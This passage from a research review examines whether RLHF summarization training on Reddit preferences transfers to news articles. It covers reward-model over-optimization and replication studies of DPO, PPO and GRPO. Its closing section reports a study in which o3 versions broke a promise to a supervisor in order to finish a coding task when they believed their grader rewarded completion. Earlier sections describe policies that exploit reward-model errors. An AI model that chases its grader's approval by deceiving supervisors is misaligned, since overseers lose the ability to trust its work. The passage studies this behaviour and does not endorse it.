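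If this holds for the 2020 experiment, Reddit comparisons can improve news summaries when the pretrained model represents good summaries of both kinds in similar ways. OpenAI's explicit reward model probably helped with the change in wording, but the math results show that an explicit model is not enough when the new task requires a different kind of judgment. Reddit and news differ in style and subject, but in both cases labelers wanted a short text that covered the main points accurately.

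### Over-optimization

A reward model that agrees with people about existing summaries may still be unsafe to train against. Reinforcement learning searches for outputs with high scores, and some of these may score highly because the reward model is wrong about them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a change of distribution caused by the training itself, since the optimized policy produces different responses from the ones people judged.

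Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect on Reddit posts. They trained several policies against an earlier reward model, which had about three quarters as much training data as the final one, and varied the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the supervised model than others. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The most extreme policy reached a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 for the main 6.7-billion-parameter policy. Its summaries were long, odd and poor, though they still gave the rough gist of the post.

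*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) turned this pattern into a formula, using a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives it as:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

$R$ is the true reward, and $d$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and the amount of its training data. (This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient.) The true reward peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. It returns to its starting level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, where the KL divergence is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as large as at the peak.

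The 2022 experiments also cast doubt on whether the KL penalty protects against over-optimizing the reward model. At a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the reward model's score without measurably improving the true reward. The penalty could still limit how far the policy moves, but so could stopping training earlier. The 2024 paper found the same rise and fall in policies trained directly on comparisons, and correcting for length did not prevent it.

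OpenAI had a further protection on Reddit, because the final reward model's training data included about 8,300 comparisons in which both summaries came from one of two policies already optimized against the previous reward model. These policies had reached KL divergences of 9.4 and 19.0, so the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, at 14, was within the range that labelers had already judged. On pairs of that policy's own Reddit summaries, the larger reward model agreed with labelers 62.3% of the time (±2.1), about as often as labelers agreed with each other (60.4%, ±5.9).

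OpenAI did not train a policy against the reward model on news articles, and the summaries in the news test came from a model trained only by imitation. Anyone using the Reddit reward model to train a news summarizer would need to collect human judgments of the new policy's summaries during training, especially of the longer ones, since length is the bias that the existing tests show most clearly.

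## Have later experiments repeated the result, and what explains it?

Three later studies trained open models on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons and tested them on CNN/DM articles. Two found that this training improved news summaries, at least for some models. The studies differ on which training method transfers best.

None of the later experiments exactly repeats the 2020 one. They used newer models and replaced the human raters with a language model. This judge compared each generated summary with the article's reference summary, and the *win rate* is the share of comparisons that the generated summary wins. OpenAI had avoided such comparisons on news because the summaries differed in length, and the references were often poor, so the win rates below are more useful for comparing policies than for judging how good the summaries are.

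### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method, DPO, that trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They started from the objective that OpenAI had used, a high reward minus a KL penalty. For any reward function $r$, the policy that does best on this objective has a known form:

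$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up a term for every possible summary of the post, which is impractical. But one can solve the equation for the reward. With $\rho(y)$ standing for the ratio $\pi_r(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, this gives:

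$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\rho(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the post, so it cancels in the usual reward-model loss, which uses only the difference between two scores. What remains is a loss for the policy itself, with $\rho$ now computed from the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

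Training makes the summary the labeler preferred, $y_w$, more probable relative to the rejected one, $y_l$, with larger adjustments when the policy has the order wrong. If $\beta = 0.1$, a 73% preference for one summary means that the ratio of the two probabilities is about 22,000 times what it was under the starting model. The policy is also an implicit reward model, the kind that performed worse under changes of wording in the experiments by Razin and colleagues.

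Rafailov and colleagues applied DPO and PPO to the same 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, which had already learned to imitate Reddit summaries. They then tested both policies on CNN/DM news articles, with GPT-4 as the judge and "forum post" changed to "news article" in its instructions. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, GPT-4 chose the DPO policy's news summaries over the reference summaries 36% of the time and the PPO policy's 26% of the time. On Reddit posts the figures had been about 61% and 57%, so both policies did much worse on news, and DPO's lead grew from 4 points to 10. Raising the temperature to 0.25 lowered the news figures to 31% and 23%.

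The DPO paper calls this initial evidence that DPO generalizes about as well as PPO, even though PPO also trains on extra Reddit posts that have no human labels. But it gives no news result for the model trained only to imitate Reddit summaries. The experiment therefore compares two ways of training on preferences, but doesn't show whether that training improved news summaries at all.

Using GPT-4 as the judge is another weakness. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But when the imitation-trained model's summaries were compared with the PPO policy's, people preferred them 43% of the time and GPT-4 only 32%. If GPT-4 is also biased against imitation-trained models on news, studies that rely on it will exaggerate the benefit of feedback.

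### A higher level, but a similar drop

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues included the missing baseline in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). They used Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to train a supervised model on Reddit summaries, a reward model on OpenAI's comparisons, and a feedback model with PPO. They also tried *best-of-16* sampling, in which the supervised model generates 16 summaries and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. GPT-4 again compared the results with the reference summaries.

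The feedback model beat the supervised model on both Reddit and news, as in the 2020 paper, and best-of-16 beat the feedback model on both. All three did worse on news, and their *generalization gaps*, the win rate on Reddit minus the win rate on news, were similar. Kirk and colleagues conclude that none of the methods generalized particularly better than the others on this task.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues claimed that feedback models generalize "much better" to new domains than supervised models. They do perform much better in new domains, but the LLaMA results do not support the claim that their performance drops less in the move. Suppose a supervised model wins 40% of comparisons on Reddit and 20% on news, while a feedback model wins 60% and 40%. The feedback model is much better on news, but both models have lost 20 points, so its lead is the same as on Reddit. The original experiment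 could not distinguish better performance on news from a smaller drop, because its main Reddit results were win rates and its news results were ratings from 1 to 7.

A similar drop is still a substantial result, because it means the model's advantage from feedback carried over to news roughly intact. The advantage would have shrunk or disappeared if the model had learned from the feedback only how to please people reading Reddit summaries. The size of a single method's drop means little, because it also depends on how good the two sets of references are. Comparing the drops of several methods on the same data is more informative.

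The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that feedback training generalizes better than imitation, especially when the new inputs are very different. This claim rests on a separate experiment in which models followed written instructions. On a moderately different set of instructions, the gaps were again about equal, but the feedback model's advantage over the supervised model in direct comparisons grew by about 3.5 percentage points. On instructions with several steps that build on one another, the feedback model's performance fell much less than the supervised model's. The paper's discussion is more cautious and describes the results as mixed after accounting for performance on the training domain.

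### Newer models and more methods

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the test with two newer open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and with GPT-5-nano as the judge. They compared several training methods, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the policy write a group of $G$ summaries of the same post. A reward model gives them scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each summary's *advantage* is its score relative to the group:

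$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\eta}$$

The small number $\eta$ prevents division by zero. If four summaries score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so their advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the fourth summary more likely and the first two less likely. PPO instead trains an additional network to estimate the expected score. Both GRPO and PPO have a KL penalty.

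The table gives win rates in percent for policies that trained only on Reddit data:

| Training on Reddit | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained only) | 44.97 | 15.96 | 41.78 | 39.14 |
| Imitation | 59.57 | 36.07 | 43.09 | 39.04 |
| DPO without imitation first | 89.87 | 58.09 | 40.74 | 41.70 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 85.17 | 38.29 | 41.10 | 40.10 |
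| Imitation, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | 48.21 | 41.70 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 51.10 | 42.80 |

Karouzos and colleagues describe 89.87% and 58.09% in their text as DPO's result on Reddit data, but their table appears to list these figures under DPO applied directly to the pretrained model. The PPO and GRPO policies went through an imitation stage first. DPO after the same imitation stage scored only 38.29% on news, barely above imitation alone.

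For Llama, the results broadly support the 2020 finding. Training with PPO or GRPO on Reddit data raised the news win rate from 36% to almost 60%. As in OpenAI's main comparison, the study also included a model trained to imitate CNN/DM reference summaries. Its news win rate was 54.90%, slightly below those of the Reddit-only PPO and GRPO policies, whereas in 2020 the news-trained model was slightly ahead. These win rates do not correct for length, so small differences are weak evidence that one policy is better than another.

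The same methods did little for OLMo. No OLMo policy in the table improved its news win rate by more than 4 points over the pretrained model. Most of the training had little effect on Reddit either, so the generalization gaps in these rows are small because there was little improvement to transfer, not because the policies generalized well.

PPO's result on Llama shows another problem with the gap, which can look excellent even when the policy does poorly on Reddit. The policy did 15 points better on news than on Reddit, but its Reddit win rate of 44.30% was below the imitation model's 59.57% and about the same as the pretrained model's. Karouzos and colleagues think this is partly because the policy forgot the Reddit task. Forgetting could explain the low Reddit score, but not why the news score rose by almost 24 points. When the imitation stage used both Reddit and news summaries, PPO reached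 62.50% on Reddit and 58.10% on news, so the high news score does not seem to depend on doing badly on Reddit.

DPO has the opposite pattern, with very high Reddit scores and large drops on news. Its drop is also larger than imitation's when measured in odds, which matters because a policy that wins 90% of comparisons has more percentage points to lose. From Reddit to news, the odds of beating the reference fall by a factor of 2.6 for imitation and 6.4 for whichever of the two DPO policies does better on news. The authors suspect that DPO learned cues that go with good summaries only on Reddit.

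Training on synthetic news data worked better than any of these methods. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote summaries of CNN/DM articles, and the researchers treated each one as preferable to the original reference. Trained only to imitate these summaries, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.37% on news and OLMo scored 70.54%. Training on a tenth of the data worked about as well, with Llama-3.1-8B scoring 83.68%. The same kind of judge had preferred the larger model's summaries to the references in 96.5% of a sample of pairs, so these gains partly reflect how poorly the references did with that judge.

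Training on the synthetic news data also made the summaries less varied. The researchers had each policy write 16 summaries of an article and measured how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means all the same. The Llama model that imitated Reddit summaries scored 0.46, and the one that imitated synthetic news summaries scored 0.07. After DPO on the synthetic data, the model used the same template for articles about food trends, Greek islands and the rules of football. Kirk and colleagues had also found that feedback training reduced the variety of summaries for a single post, and that a stronger KL penalty reduced it further. This may matter little for a summarizer, because most readers want only one good summary.

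Karouzos and colleagues checked their judge against people only on question answering, using 60 pairs of answers from each of two forums. Individual annotators agreed with the judge 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. For summaries, they cite earlier checks of GPT-4, a different model. The 2020 ratings are therefore still more direct evidence of what people think of such news summaries, although the raters were OpenAI's own labelers.

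### Why might the training transfer?

One explanation is that people want much the same things from summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, so a model trained on Reddit preferences has learned most of what it needs for news. The best evidence for this comes from the reward models. The one Kirk and colleagues trained matched human choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit and 71.6% on news, a drop of 4.2 points. In OpenAI's tests, labelers also agreed with each other less on news, by 3.9 points, so most of the drop may come from less consistent human choices.

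Best-of-16 is a more practical test of the same idea, in which the reward model scores the news summaries themselves. Its choices beat the PPO policy. The supervised model and best-of-16 also had the same generalization gap. Kirk and colleagues infer that the supervised model accounts for the whole drop, because a reward model that had also become worse on news would have added to it. This partly addresses a question OpenAI left open, since it never used its reward model to improve news summaries. However, picking the best of 16 is mild optimization. It gives a KL divergence from the supervised model of at most $\ln 16 - 15/16 \approx 1.8$, compared with 14 for OpenAI's main policy, so the result does not rule out over-optimization at higher KL divergences.

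In a study of question answering, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on preferences from a forum for engineers and tested them on cooking questions. The performance gaps were mostly small, and the researchers suggest that clarity and directness count as helpful on both forums. But the models often answered cooking questions as an engineer would. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one model explained how they stop fat from smoking and catching fire. The judge often rated such answers as helpful, so a model can have a high win rate without adapting to what readers in the new domain expect.

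Skills from pretraining must also play a part. A Llama model trained only on Reddit comparisons cannot have learned from them how news stories work, yet its news win rate rose from 16% to 58%. The pretrained model probably had most of the necessary ability but did not reliably use it when asked for a summary. A small amount of synthetic data was enough to reach 83%, which suggests the same. The starting model matters too, since the same Reddit data helped Llama and OLMo by very different amounts. The comparison doesn't show which difference between the two models is responsible, and the researchers also used some different training settings for them.

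Pretraining alone cannot explain why models trained on human feedback beat supervised models that started from the same pretrained model, either in 2020 or in later experiments. A better explanation is that people judge summaries of Reddit posts and news articles by similar standards.

Another possibility is that the policy benefits from training on its own samples. Imitation uses text written by people, and DPO uses a fixed set of summaries that in these studies came mostly from other models. PPO and GRPO score what the policy writes, so they can correct the mistakes it makes. The Llama results fit this idea, since after the same imitation stage PPO and GRPO reached almost 60% on news while DPO reached 38%.

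Training on a policy's own samples may help in some setups, but it doesn't seem necessary for the benefit of feedback to reach news. DPO did better than PPO on news in the experiment by Rafailov and colleagues. DPO without an imitation stage did almost as well on news as PPO and GRPO, so imitating Reddit summaries may have caused much of DPO's trouble. But the imitation stage helped a related method, KTO, raising its news win rate from 41.00% to 51.10%. Best-of-16 is the strongest evidence against needing to train on a policy's own samples. It selects from the supervised model's samples without further training, and Kirk and colleagues found that it worked better than PPO on both Reddit posts and news.

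### What the policy learned to pursue

Good transfer does not show whether a model aims at quality or at its grader's approval, because labelers wanted similar things on Reddit and on news, so both aims would lead to similar summaries. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these aims by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned copies of each on invented documents. Some copies were taught that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others were taught the reverse. The copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports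 that a version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These results come from short coding tasks and a single training run, and the much weaker summarizers of 2020 may have had no concept of a grader. A comparable test of a summarizer would need cases where its grader and its readers want different summaries, and the move from Reddit to news provided few of them.
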